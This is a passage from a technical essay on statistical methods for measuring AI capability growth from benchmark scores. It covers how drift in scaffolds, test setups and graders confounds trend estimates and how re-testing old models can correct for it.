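The ECI's arbitrary zero is a harmless version of this ambiguity, because moving it shifts every year's capability by the same amount. If links can change over time, an analyst can shift each year's capability by a different amount without changing the fit, which alters the growth rate.

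Drift that affects one benchmark more than the others is a different matter. Imagine ten benchmarks with a slope of 1. Over a year, nine of them rise by 1.0 logit and the tenth by 1.6. The extra 0.6 is plainly visible, and with enough questions there is no doubt that the tenth benchmark has moved relative to the rest. But a gap between benchmarks doesn't determine which of them moved. The estimate of capability growth depends on what the analyst assumes to be stable:

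| Assumption | Capability growth | Drift of the nine | Drift of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the nine is stable | 1.0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| The tenth is stable | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| The average drift is zero | 1.06 | −0.06 | +0.54 |

Most people would choose the first row because one benchmark is more likely to have changed than nine. That is sensible if the links move for unrelated reasons. It is much less convincing if testers adopted a better scaffold on nine benchmarks and never updated the tenth, although scores on the tenth would then normally rise more slowly than the others, not faster. If a general improvement adds another 0.5 to all ten, every capability growth figure in the table rises by 0.5 and the estimated drifts do not change.

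An unexpected score can also come from the model rather than the test. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code. A scaffold that happened to suit Claude models could produce the same pattern, so it makes sense to check how the tests were run before interpreting a misfit.

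Analysts can also use several benchmarks to estimate the variances. If the links move independently, only capability can move two benchmarks together. With slopes of 1, the covariance between their changes is then q, even if each link is a random walk. In the running example, this covariance is 0.05, the correct value of q. But if half of each link's variance of 0.04 comes from a shared cause, the covariance is 0.07, and the analyst overestimates q by 40% by again attributing the shared drift to capability.

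Shared causes are easier to identify for benchmarks than for moose counts. Wallin and Wallin found a correlation in countability between their two areas, but it was only just significant (p = 0.048).

Drift that affects all benchmarks can in principle still be detected if it is not proportional to their slopes. Suppose a new setup adds 0.4 logits to every benchmark while capability rises by 0.5. A benchmark with a slope of 1 then rises by 0.9 logits, and one with a slope of 3 rises by 1.9. Dividing the difference between these gains, 1.0, by the difference in slopes, 2, gives the correct capability growth of 0.5. This works only if the analyst knows that the setup added the same number of logits to both benchmarks. Otherwise, the two scores could be explained equally well by capability growth of 0.9 and the steeper benchmark becoming 0.8 logits harder.

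### A changing slope

The link's slope can change as well as its level. On a single benchmark with a difficulty of 0, logits of 1, 2 and 3 could come from a slope of 1 and capability that rises from 1 to 3, or from capability that stays at 1 while the slope triples. If two models took the test each year, a steeper slope would also widen the gap between their scores, and a reader might conclude that the stronger model's lead in capability had grown.

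Benchmarks of different difficulty can expose such a change. For example, a model with capability 2 has logits of 2 and 1 on two benchmarks with difficulties 0 and 1 and slopes of 1. If both slopes double while capability stays the same, the logits become 4 and 2. An analyst who keeps the slopes at 1 would infer a capability of 4 from the first benchmark and 3 from the second. These estimates conflict, so something other than capability must have changed.

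But this check relies on the links' positions staying fixed. If they can move too, capability of 4 explains both scores, provided that the second benchmark has become one logit harder. The general formula is

kₜλ_b(θₜ − d_b) = λ_b(kₜθₜ − d_b) + λ_b(1 − kₜ)d_b

The left side multiplies all the slopes by kₜ. The right side leaves the slopes unchanged, multiplies capability by kₜ, and shifts each benchmark by an amount that depends on its difficulty. If a model lets slopes and positions vary freely, the two sides cannot be distinguished. Adding flexibility makes the model more realistic, but each new kind of movement needs its own anchor.

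### What a Bayesian fit reports

An ordinary fit of an unidentified model often fails visibly, for instance with enormous standard errors, but a Bayesian fit usually runs smoothly and gives a definite answer with a reasonable-looking interval. That answer depends partly on the prior, because the scores determine only the total change and the prior determines how it is split between capability and link drift.

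Suppose three analysts have so much data that they know the total trend μ + δ is exactly 1.0 logit a year. All of them expected capability growth of about 0.5 and no drift, but they differ in how sure they were of each. The priors are bell curves:

| Analyst | Standard deviation of prior for growth | Standard deviation of prior for drift | Estimated capability growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
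| Trusts the tests | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.76 to 1.14 |
| Undecided | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.47 to 1.03 |
| Distrusts the tests | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.74 |

Scores rose by 0.5 more than any of the analysts expected. Each analyst splits this extra 0.5 between capability and link drift in proportion to their prior variances, as the Kalman filter did. The first analyst, whose prior variances are 0.09 for capability and 0.01 for link drift, attributes 90% of it to capability, and the last attributes 10%. Their intervals don't overlap, although both analysts used the same unlimited data and made no mistakes.

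More scores of the same kind cannot resolve the analysts' disagreement. The probability of the data depends only on the total, so once the total is known, the posterior for the split is the same as the prior for the split given that total. The undecided analyst starts with a standard deviation of 0.20 for capability growth. If q + v is 0.09 a year and sampling noise is negligible, this falls to 0.16 after three years of data and 0.144 after thirty, and it can never go below 0.141. All of the reduction comes from learning the total.

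The same is true of the variances. In the framework of Fuglstad and colleagues, an analyst can set independent priors for the total variance and for capability's share of it. With a random-walk link and a single benchmark, the posterior for the share will then exactly match the prior, which makes the problem easy to spot. The problem is harder to spot with the moose model's ω, which splits standard deviation rather than variance. For a given τ, the total variance is half as large at ω = 0.5 as at 0 or 1, so learning the total can shift the distribution of ω even when the data contain no information about the split. Wallin and Wallin started from a uniform prior for ω and got a posterior that was far from uniform, which they could interpret as a finding because their link had a constant mean. Under a random-walk link, a similar change in ω would not show that the data had informed the split.

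Leaving out the prior may not avoid the problem. Ho and colleagues fit the ECI by least squares with a small penalty on large parameter values, a common way to keep estimates stable. If someone added a drift term to such a fit and penalised the squares of growth and drift equally, the fit would split a total of 1.0 into 0.5 of growth and 0.5 of drift, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². The estimate of link drift would come entirely from the penalty.

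### A check for answers that come from the prior

An analyst can find out fairly cheaply whether a result depends on the scores or on the assumptions:

1. Fix the drift δ at a series of values, such as 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.0 logit a year, and refit everything else each time without a prior for growth.
2. Compare how well the versions fit. If they fit equally well while estimated capability growth falls from 1.0 to 0, the scores contain no information about the split.
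3. Refit the full Bayesian model with the priors for growth and drift swapped, as in the first and last rows of the table above. A large change in the estimate, with no change in the predicted scores, confirms that the prior chose the answer.
4. Simulate long series from worlds A, B and C, with some noise added, and fit the model to each. If it returns the same capability growth for all three, it will not do better on real scores.

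The first two steps trace a likelihood profile. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues drew such profiles for some of their failed simulations, some stretches were flat and others were jagged or had two peaks. Many of the confidence intervals missed the true value. Their profiles had some shape because the model was identifiable in theory. For two random walks, the profile is completely flat, and for a slowly fading link it is so nearly flat that a chance fluctuation in a short series could tilt it either way.

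The fourth step is worth doing even when the theory is favourable, because it also catches failures unrelated to drift, such as a series that is too short or software that stops at the wrong answer. But the simulation must include the kind of drift the analyst is worried about. If the simulated links only fluctuate, the model will pass easily, and the result will not apply to links that improve year after year.

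When the profile is flat, the analyst can still publish capability growth as a function of the drift, δ. In the three-worlds example, that function is 1.0 − δ. Readers can then substitute their own estimate of how much test setups improved. An estimate of 0 to 0.3 logits a year gives capability growth of 0.7 to 1.0, while allowing for an improvement of 0.6 means that growth may have been as low as 0.4.

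## Re-testing old models to measure how the link has moved

A model's weights stay the same after training, so testers can run a 2024 model again in 2026 on the same questions, but with the newer prompt, scaffold and token budget. Apart from noise, any difference between the two scores comes from the setup. Such a *re-test* measures the link drift, which can't be determined from ordinary scores alone. Ecologists can't recount last year's moose herd in this way, because some of the moose have died and new calves have been born.

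### The estimator

Suppose model m takes a benchmark at time s and again at time t, each time in the setup then in use. Its two scores are

logit(y_ms) = λ(θ_m − d) + c_s + ε_ms

logit(y_mt) = λ(θ_m − d) + c_t + ε_mt

Capability, difficulty and slope are the same in both lines, so they cancel when we subtract the first line from the second:

logit(y_mt) − logit(y_ms) = (c_t − c_s) + noise

The change in an old model's logit is therefore an estimate of how far the link has moved. An analyst who applies that estimate to other models also has to assume that the new setup shifts all their logits by the same amount. This assumption fails when a better scaffold helps some models more than others.

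In the three-worlds example, a re-test score of 50% for the year-0 model would mean that the link did not move and all 3 logits of the gain were capability growth. A score of 86% would mean that the link moved by 1.8 logits, leaving 1.2 logits of capability growth. A score of 95% would mean that the link moved by 3 logits and capability did not grow.

Subtracting the link's shift gives the same answer as comparing the newest model with the old one in the newest setup. Estimating the shift is still useful because testers can usually afford to re-run only a few models, and the shift lets them correct the old scores of the others.

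### How precise a re-test is

With 484 questions and a success rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of 0.09 logits, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 0.13. Averaging the difference over five models reduces this to about 0.06 if their errors are independent.

The real error may be smaller because both runs use the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions partly cancels. If a model's result changes on only 20% of the questions, the standard error for that model is about 0.08 instead of 0.13. The real error could also be larger if the five models' errors are correlated, for instance because a server problem during the week of the re-tests lowered all their scores. With a correlation of 0.25, the standard error of the average is 0.08 instead of 0.06.

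It also helps to re-run models in the middle of the range, since a score of 5% has a standard error of 0.21 logits.

### The re-test as an extra observation

In the state-space model, a re-test adds an observation whose equation contains the link but not the newest model's capability. The re-test still changes the estimate of that capability, because the estimates of the link and the capability are correlated.

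In the earlier worked update, the Kalman filter put capability at 1.32 and the link at 0.14. Let c be measured from the setup in which the older models first ran, and suppose that re-tests of those models show an average shift of 0.34 logits. The result depends on how many models the testers re-ran:

| Re-test | Estimate of c | Estimate of θ | Standard deviation of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 1.32 | 0.18 |
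| One old model | 0.27 | 1.21 | 0.13 |
| Five old models | 0.32 | 1.16 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 0.34 | 1.14 | 0.09 |

Re-running one old model on 484 questions reduces the standard deviation to well below 0.17, the value it would have reached with unlimited questions for the new model.

Regular re-tests also solve the identification problem for two random walks. The average yearly shift estimates the link's trend δ, and the variance of the shifts, minus the sampling variance, estimates v. The ordinary scores give μ + δ and q + v, so subtracting δ and v leaves the capability terms μ and q. If testers re-run five different models every year, the error in total link drift after ten years is about 0.18 logits. Without re-tests, it was 0.47 logits, even for an analyst who knew both trends.

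### Epoch's new SWE-bench setup

In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to resolve real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects by changing the code so that it passes the project's tests. In February 2026, Epoch AI replaced its scaffold, test environments and token limits for this benchmark, then re-ran key models. Their performance improved significantly, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

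The changelog contains no before-and-after scores. For a sense of scale, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold on this benchmark changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

A change in the questions could explain only a small part of a large rise. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. Even if a model solved all 484 and none of the 16, leaving those out would raise its score by only 3.2 percentage points. Omitting the 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another SWE-bench leaderboard by 0.1 points. The rise therefore came almost entirely from the setup, although re-running everything at once can't separate the effects of the scaffold, the environments and the token limits. An analyst can correct the trend without separating them.

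By default, Epoch's chart now shows only results from the new version. This avoids mixing results that have two different links, but it also removes any older model that nobody re-ran.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), has the kind of numbers the estimator needs. CAIS ran three models on a related coding benchmark with two scaffolds: OpenAI's Codex and Terminus-2, which offers only a command line.

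| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 0.60 |

The average shift is 0.42 logits. For another model that scores 40% with Terminus-2, applying this shift gives a predicted score of about 50% with Codex. But the three shifts differ so much that this prediction could easily be off by several points.

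### METR's change of tasks and software

In January 2026, METR changed the tasks and the setup of its time-horizon test at the same time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. This brought the total from 170 tasks to 228. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

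The estimated time horizons of the same models then changed in different directions. They fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Among models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which means 26% more doublings a year. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but 20% is the reduction in the doubling time.

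METR ran some models in both versions of the software, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. For three models, there are results for all four combinations of tasks and software (time horizons in minutes):

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
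| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Moving from Vivaria to Inspect shortened o3's estimated horizon by 17% on the old tasks and lengthened it by 3% on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks lengthened it by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. For GPT-4o, the new tasks shortened the horizon in both Vivaria and Inspect. Lowering the estimates for weaker models and raising them for stronger ones makes the trend steeper, even though no model has changed.

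METR also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks in both systems. From Vivaria to Inspect, Sonnet's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus's fell from 289 to 270. Across all five models, the horizon fell about 6% on average, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so there is no clear sign of a general shift. When METR compared the results task by task, however, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR attributes most of the revision's effect to the new tasks and random noise, and these results support that. The results also suggest that the stretched scale Costa found between the two versions came mainly from the tasks.

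An analyst could make more use of the 115 tasks that, by METR's counts, kept the same definition in both versions. If these tasks keep their old difficulties in the model and the new or rewritten tasks get their own, the two versions share a scale without assuming that the new tasks are as hard as the old ones.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. For the longer trend since 2019, it kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and again found a doubling time of 196 days. This result is weak evidence that the revision didn't change the long-run trend, because the calculation assumes no shift for the three oldest models. If their horizons had fallen as much as those of the GPT-4 versions, the long-run trend would also be steeper.

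### An index that changes its own scale

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a composite index of benchmark scores. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) wanted to use the index in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* to study how quickly models lose market share. They found that it had gone through three named versions since 2024 and had changed scale at least five more times without a new name. When they compared the same models' scores before and after such a change, the median ratio was between 0.56 and 0.88.

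At a ratio of 0.56, an unchanged model's score falls from 50 points to 28 in one revision. Even at the mildest ratio, 0.88, five revisions would leave it with just over half its original score. Anyone who joined the published scores into one line would greatly underestimate progress. Artificial Analysis rescales the index when it revises its benchmarks, so these drops, unlike the change from Epoch's upgrade, mainly reflect different questions and aren't evidence that the models were elicited less well.

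Zhang and colleagues tried two corrections. The simpler one applies the re-test estimator to every published score, modeling the logarithm of each score as the sum of an effect for the model and an effect for the date the score appeared. Because each model's effect is constant over time, any change of scale appears in the date effects.

The other correction is applied to each benchmark separately. Zhang and colleagues treat a benchmark as a new item, with its own difficulty and slope, if more than half of the models scored on two successive dates have a different score on the second and the median change is at least one percentage point. This turned 33 benchmark fields into 40 items, linked by models with scores on several of them, such as GPT-4o from May 2024, which has scores on 17. The two corrected scales rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

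Treating a revised benchmark as a new item needs more data than estimating a single shift, but it lets the slope change. Both corrections assume that each model version's capability is fixed, so Zhang and colleagues count a model name that points to updated weights as a separate version.

However, their rule detects a new setup only if the tester applies it to models that already have scores. If a tester uses a better scaffold for new releases and leaves the old results alone, no published score changes, so the rule doesn't create a new item and the improvement counts as capability. This kind of drift is the most harmful to a trend and the least likely to show up in published scores.

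### How fisheries correct for better gear

In fisheries, the link between the size of a stock and the catch also changes steadily, because boats acquire GPS, echo-sounders and better fish finders and so catch more fish per day from the same stock. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly examined more than 50 studies of this "technological creep" and concluded that fishing power grows by an average of 2% a year, according to SeafoodSource's *Study technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years pressuring stocks*.

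The correction multiplies recorded effort by the growth in fishing power to get the *effective effort*. Catch per unit of effective effort then indicates the size of the stock. If fishing power grows by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, so if a fleet's catch per boat-day stays the same over that time, the stock has halved. Pauly warns in *New technology allows fleets to double fishing capacity* (2019) that people who overlook the rise in fishing power can deplete a stock without realising it.

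In the benchmark model, this means taking δ from an outside study instead of estimating it from the scores. This works, but an error in the rate compounds over time. If the fleet's fishing power really grew by 1% a year, the stock is at 71% of its original size after 35 years, but if it grew by 3%, the stock is at 36%. The average from 50 studies may also be wrong for a particular fleet, just as the gain from one organisation's new scaffold may be a poor guide to another's.

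A re-test avoids both problems because it measures the total shift in the analyst's own test. With the same model and 484 questions, the standard error is about 0.13 logits whether the two setups are one year apart or five, as long as the scores stay near the middle of the range.

### What human test-takers can anchor

People are another possible anchor, since their abilities change little from year to year. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled professionals need to complete it. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure by estimating each task's difficulty from AI models' successes and failures alone. On METR's tasks, those estimates closely followed the logarithm of human completion time (R² = 0.81). Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

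Human times therefore give the difficulty d an understandable unit and make different sets of tasks comparable. They don't separate θ from c, because a better scaffold for the model doesn't change how long a task takes a person. If new scaffolds raise c by half a unit on the scale of Liu and colleagues, the time horizon of a model with frozen weights grows by 50% (2.26^0.5 ≈ 1.5), even though the human times haven't changed.

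A task's difficulty for AI doesn't perfectly match the time it takes humans. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers letting the two differ, and judges that this is relatively unlikely to move the results outside their confidence intervals.

Human anchors are also weakest for the hardest tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. If every human time were 30% too high, all horizons would be too long by the same factor and the growth rate would not change. But if only the long tasks had inflated times, only the strongest models' horizons would be too long, and progress would look faster than it was. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

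### Practical limits

The old model may no longer be available. Zhang and colleagues find that developers announce a version's retirement after a median of 11 months and stop serving it after 16. A three-year re-test like the one in the three-worlds example would therefore often be impossible. Testers can instead build a chain, running the year-0 model in the year-1 setup, the year-1 model in the year-2 setup and so on, and adding up the shifts. With five models at each step, the standard error over three years is about 0.10 logits. METR also had to work around retirements, running an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview on the new tasks in the old software before their developer withdrew them.

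Models with downloadable weights don't have this problem, since anyone can keep a copy. Testers can also run a new model in an old setup, because the estimator works for any model tested in both setups. This requires working copies of the old software, and the estimated shift can be misleading if the old setup handicaps new models in particular, as ARC Prize's Standard harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

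Frozen weights don't guarantee an unchanged service either. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, through different hosting companies, and every model's scores differed by host. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. One host ignored the reasoning-effort setting for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, so all three levels performed the same.

Epoch AI also found that hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones, and that hosts tend to fix their bugs over time. A re-test that uses a launch-week score as the baseline can therefore overstate the shift caused by a new setup. Suppose hosting bugs lowered a model's first score from 50% to 47%, and the model scores 55% in the new setup a year later. The measured shift is 0.32 logits, but only 0.20 of it comes from the new setup. Re-running the old setup on the same day as the new one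 would remove this error.

The computer that runs the tasks can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Infrastructure noise* explains that when a task has a strict memory limit, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. In a re-test on a machine with more memory, the extra successes would look like part of the link's shift, so testers should record the hardware along with the scaffold.

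A harder problem is deciding what the "same" new setup is for an old model. METR first tries each new model on a small set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes spurious failures. If testers re-run an old model in the scaffold they chose for the newest one, they measure the effect of that scaffold, which will usually understate the drift. To measure how much better they have become at elicitation, they need to repeat the whole selection process for the old model. This takes more work, but people interested in current-best capability need it.

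The time and work involved limit how many models testers can re-run. According to METR, a single time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software fails and people have to check for cheating. A re-test often needs only a subset of the questions. Testing five models on 97 questions each takes about as many runs as testing one model on all 484, and it estimates the average shift with the same standard error, about 0.13 logits. Using five models is usually better because it also shows whether they benefited equally.

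When only the scorer changes, testers who saved the models' answers don't need to run the models again. Snorkel AI (2026) replaced the single AI judge for its coding benchmark with a panel of two, and scores fell by around 4% on average. Testers can measure such a shift by marking the saved answers with both the old and new judges. This avoids noise from new attempts and works even for retired models.

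## When a better scaffold helps some models more than others

Re-tests of old models can correct a trend only if the new setup adds the same number of logits to every model. Suppose it doesn't:

| | Old setup | New setup | Gain from the new setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% | 0.41 logits |
| New model | 50% | 75% | 1.10 logits |

A chart of launch-day scores would show only two of these four numbers, the old model's 40% and the new model's 75%, a rise of 1.50 logits. The setup change adds 0.41 logits to the old model's score, which would leave 1.10 logits, or 73% of the rise, for capability, but it adds 1.10 logits to the new model's score, which would leave 0.41 logits, or 27%.

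The two answers differ by 0.69 logits because the new setup helps the new model that much more than it helps the old one. Statisticians call this difference an *interaction*. This part of the rise appears only when the new model is run with the new setup, so nothing in the scores justifies crediting it to just one of them.

More data would not settle which calculation to use, because both would still be correct even if unlimited questions made the four percentages exact. An analyst who has only launch-day scores is missing a fact about the link. Here the analyst knows the results for all four combinations and only has to choose a definition. Averaging the two answers, which gives 50%, is also a convention.

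The choice can depend on what someone means by progress. If they mean fixed-setup capability, they have to specify the setup, because the new model leads by 0.41 logits in the old one and 1.10 in the new one. If they mean current-best capability, the full 1.50 logits count, since people could get 40% before and can get 75% now. If they mean eventual-best capability, they would use the new setup, because it gives a higher lower bound for each model. But the 1.10-logit lead is provisional, as a later setup might help the old model more than the new one.

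### Old and new models in the same two scaffolds

A few published results fill in all four cells. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team built a common scaffold for it, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by that team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and almost ten points less with Claude Code. The newer model therefore appears 9 points worse than the older one with CORE-Agent, but about 36 points better with Claude Code.

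*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found the opposite pattern. The baseline was mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line. OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold, added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for its successor.

The last two columns of this table give capability's share of the total rise in logits, with the scaffold change measured first on the old model and then on the new one:

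| Models | Scaffolds | Old model | New model | Share, using old model | Share, using new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | CORE-Agent, Claude Code | 33%, 47% | 44%, 62% | 51% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 | CORE-Agent, Claude Code | 51%, about 42% | 42%, 78% | 130% | −30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 | mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands | 52.8%, 66.4% | 64.9%, 70.4% | 25% | 67% |

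On CORE-Bench, the choice of scaffold hardly matters for the two Sonnet models, but it determines whether capability rose or fell between the two Opus models. CORE-Bench has only 45 tasks, so each of these interactions has a standard error of about 0.6 logits. The Opus interaction of 1.95 logits is too large to be luck. The Sonnet interaction is only 0.14 logits, but its true value could easily be large in either direction.

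An older OpenAI model also gained more from a better scaffold than a newer one did. CAIS found that switching from Terminus-2 to Codex on SWE-Bench Pro added about 25 points for GPT-5 and 4 for GPT-5.4. Progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 therefore looks about 21 points larger when tested with Terminus-2 than with Codex.

A change of scorer can also favour some models. When the HAL team checked Opus 4.5's failed CORE-Bench tasks by hand, they found eight correct answers that the grader had rejected. Accepting these and removing one impossible task raised the score from 78% to 95%. The best agents scored around 20% when the team built the benchmark, and they rarely reached the cases where the grader was too strict. Re-marking a weak old model's saved answers would have barely changed its score.

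### Controlled comparisons

Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on the same GAIA tasks. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work between three roles, and planner-then-executor writes a full plan before it uses any tools. These are the accuracies on the harder questions, Level 2, leaving out runs that a software fault ended:

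| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus had the largest gap, 28 points. Before the experiment, Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The prediction held for the Claude models on the easier Level 1 questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. A test for interaction was highly significant however Starace handled the faulty runs.

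The study has three flaws that affect these numbers. First, ReAct had a web browser where the other scaffolds had web search, and it had no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores on them differ by only one point and Sonnet's by three, so different tools may account for much of the 28 points. Haiku's scores on those two scaffolds still differ by 26 points, so the weakest model is the most sensitive to the scaffold after all. But the interaction between model and scaffold remains, because planner-then-executor does much worse than Planner-Actor-Rater with Haiku and clearly better with Gemini.

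Second, 348 of the 6,255 planned runs did not finish, all with Claude models and most in the two structured scaffolds. If unfinished runs count as failures, the gap for Opus halves to 14 points. Third, Starace ran every model with reasoning mode off to limit costs. A scaffold that adds a planning step may help less when the model can already plan in its reasoning.

METR found much smaller differences in February 2026. It normally runs its time-horizon tests with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals. METR compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results (bootstrapping), Claude Code beat ReAct for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe for GPT-5 in 14.5%,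 so Triframe was probably slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

In a further test, METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. The lack of a user may have been another handicap. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered to do more work for a user who didn't exist, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan that wasn't working. People normally use both products interactively and can step in when this happens. The choice of scaffold can still matter. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, and GPT-5 does better with Triframe, so METR was comparing each developer's scaffold with whichever of its own two worked better for that model.

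*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) compared two models in three open-source scaffolds. The same model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points across scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The comparison used 50 tasks, too few to rule out differences of several points.

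None of these comparisons shows how much a score changes when testers repeat the same run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this for seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating the same run changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. No scaffold was best on average.

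Some pairs of model and scaffold were exceptions. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. An analyst who used OpenCode's effect on one of these models to estimate its effect on the other would get the direction wrong.

### Why the results differ

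Luck explains some of the disagreement, but it can't explain a jump from 42% to 78%. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Even with 445 tasks, a difference must be about 5 points to be detected four times out of five. Studies with small samples therefore miss real effects and tend to overestimate the ones they detect.

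Many of the large effects seem to come from faults in how a model and a scaffold work together. Qwen3.8-27B's deficit is an example. When one of its responses reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. Raising the limit appeared to help. Liu and Han also point to an earlier study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The ARC-AGI-3 harness that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning is a similar case. METR looked for such problems after its runs and re-scored correct answers that had failed only because they contained spaces or line breaks. When testers find and correct faults like these, good scaffolds may well perform similarly.

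Which models benefit most from a better scaffold also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and the more complex OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes a few functions, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. On ProgramBench, where the model has to write a whole program from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. A complex scaffold can compensate for some of a weak model's limitations on a routine task, but on an open-ended task the model may need to be strong to make use of it. The DeepSeek models fit this pattern less well, since those in the middle of the range gained the most on SWE-bench Pro.

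A scaffold may also help the model it was built for more than it helps others. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes an automated method that adapts scaffolds to individual models for computer security tasks. A scaffold adapted to Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. The same scaffold raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, but the scaffold adapted to Gemma raised it by 32.2.

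To explain the CORE-Bench results, the HAL team's post similarly suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. It also suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. METR's near tie for the same model is evidence against a general advantage for Claude Code and makes an explanation specific to CORE-Agent more likely.

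Reasoning settings are another possible cause. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds. Starace's gaps might therefore have been quite different with reasoning switched on, though the direction is hard to predict.

How much scaffolds improve over time matters most for a trend. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code, and its score on the 45 hard tasks was within one task of its score in the current version. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold that found no significant gain for a fixed model. Routine updates to a mature scaffold probably cause little link drift, but repairing a bad match between model and scaffold can cause a lot of drift suddenly, and for only some models.

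### Rankings, scores and forecasts

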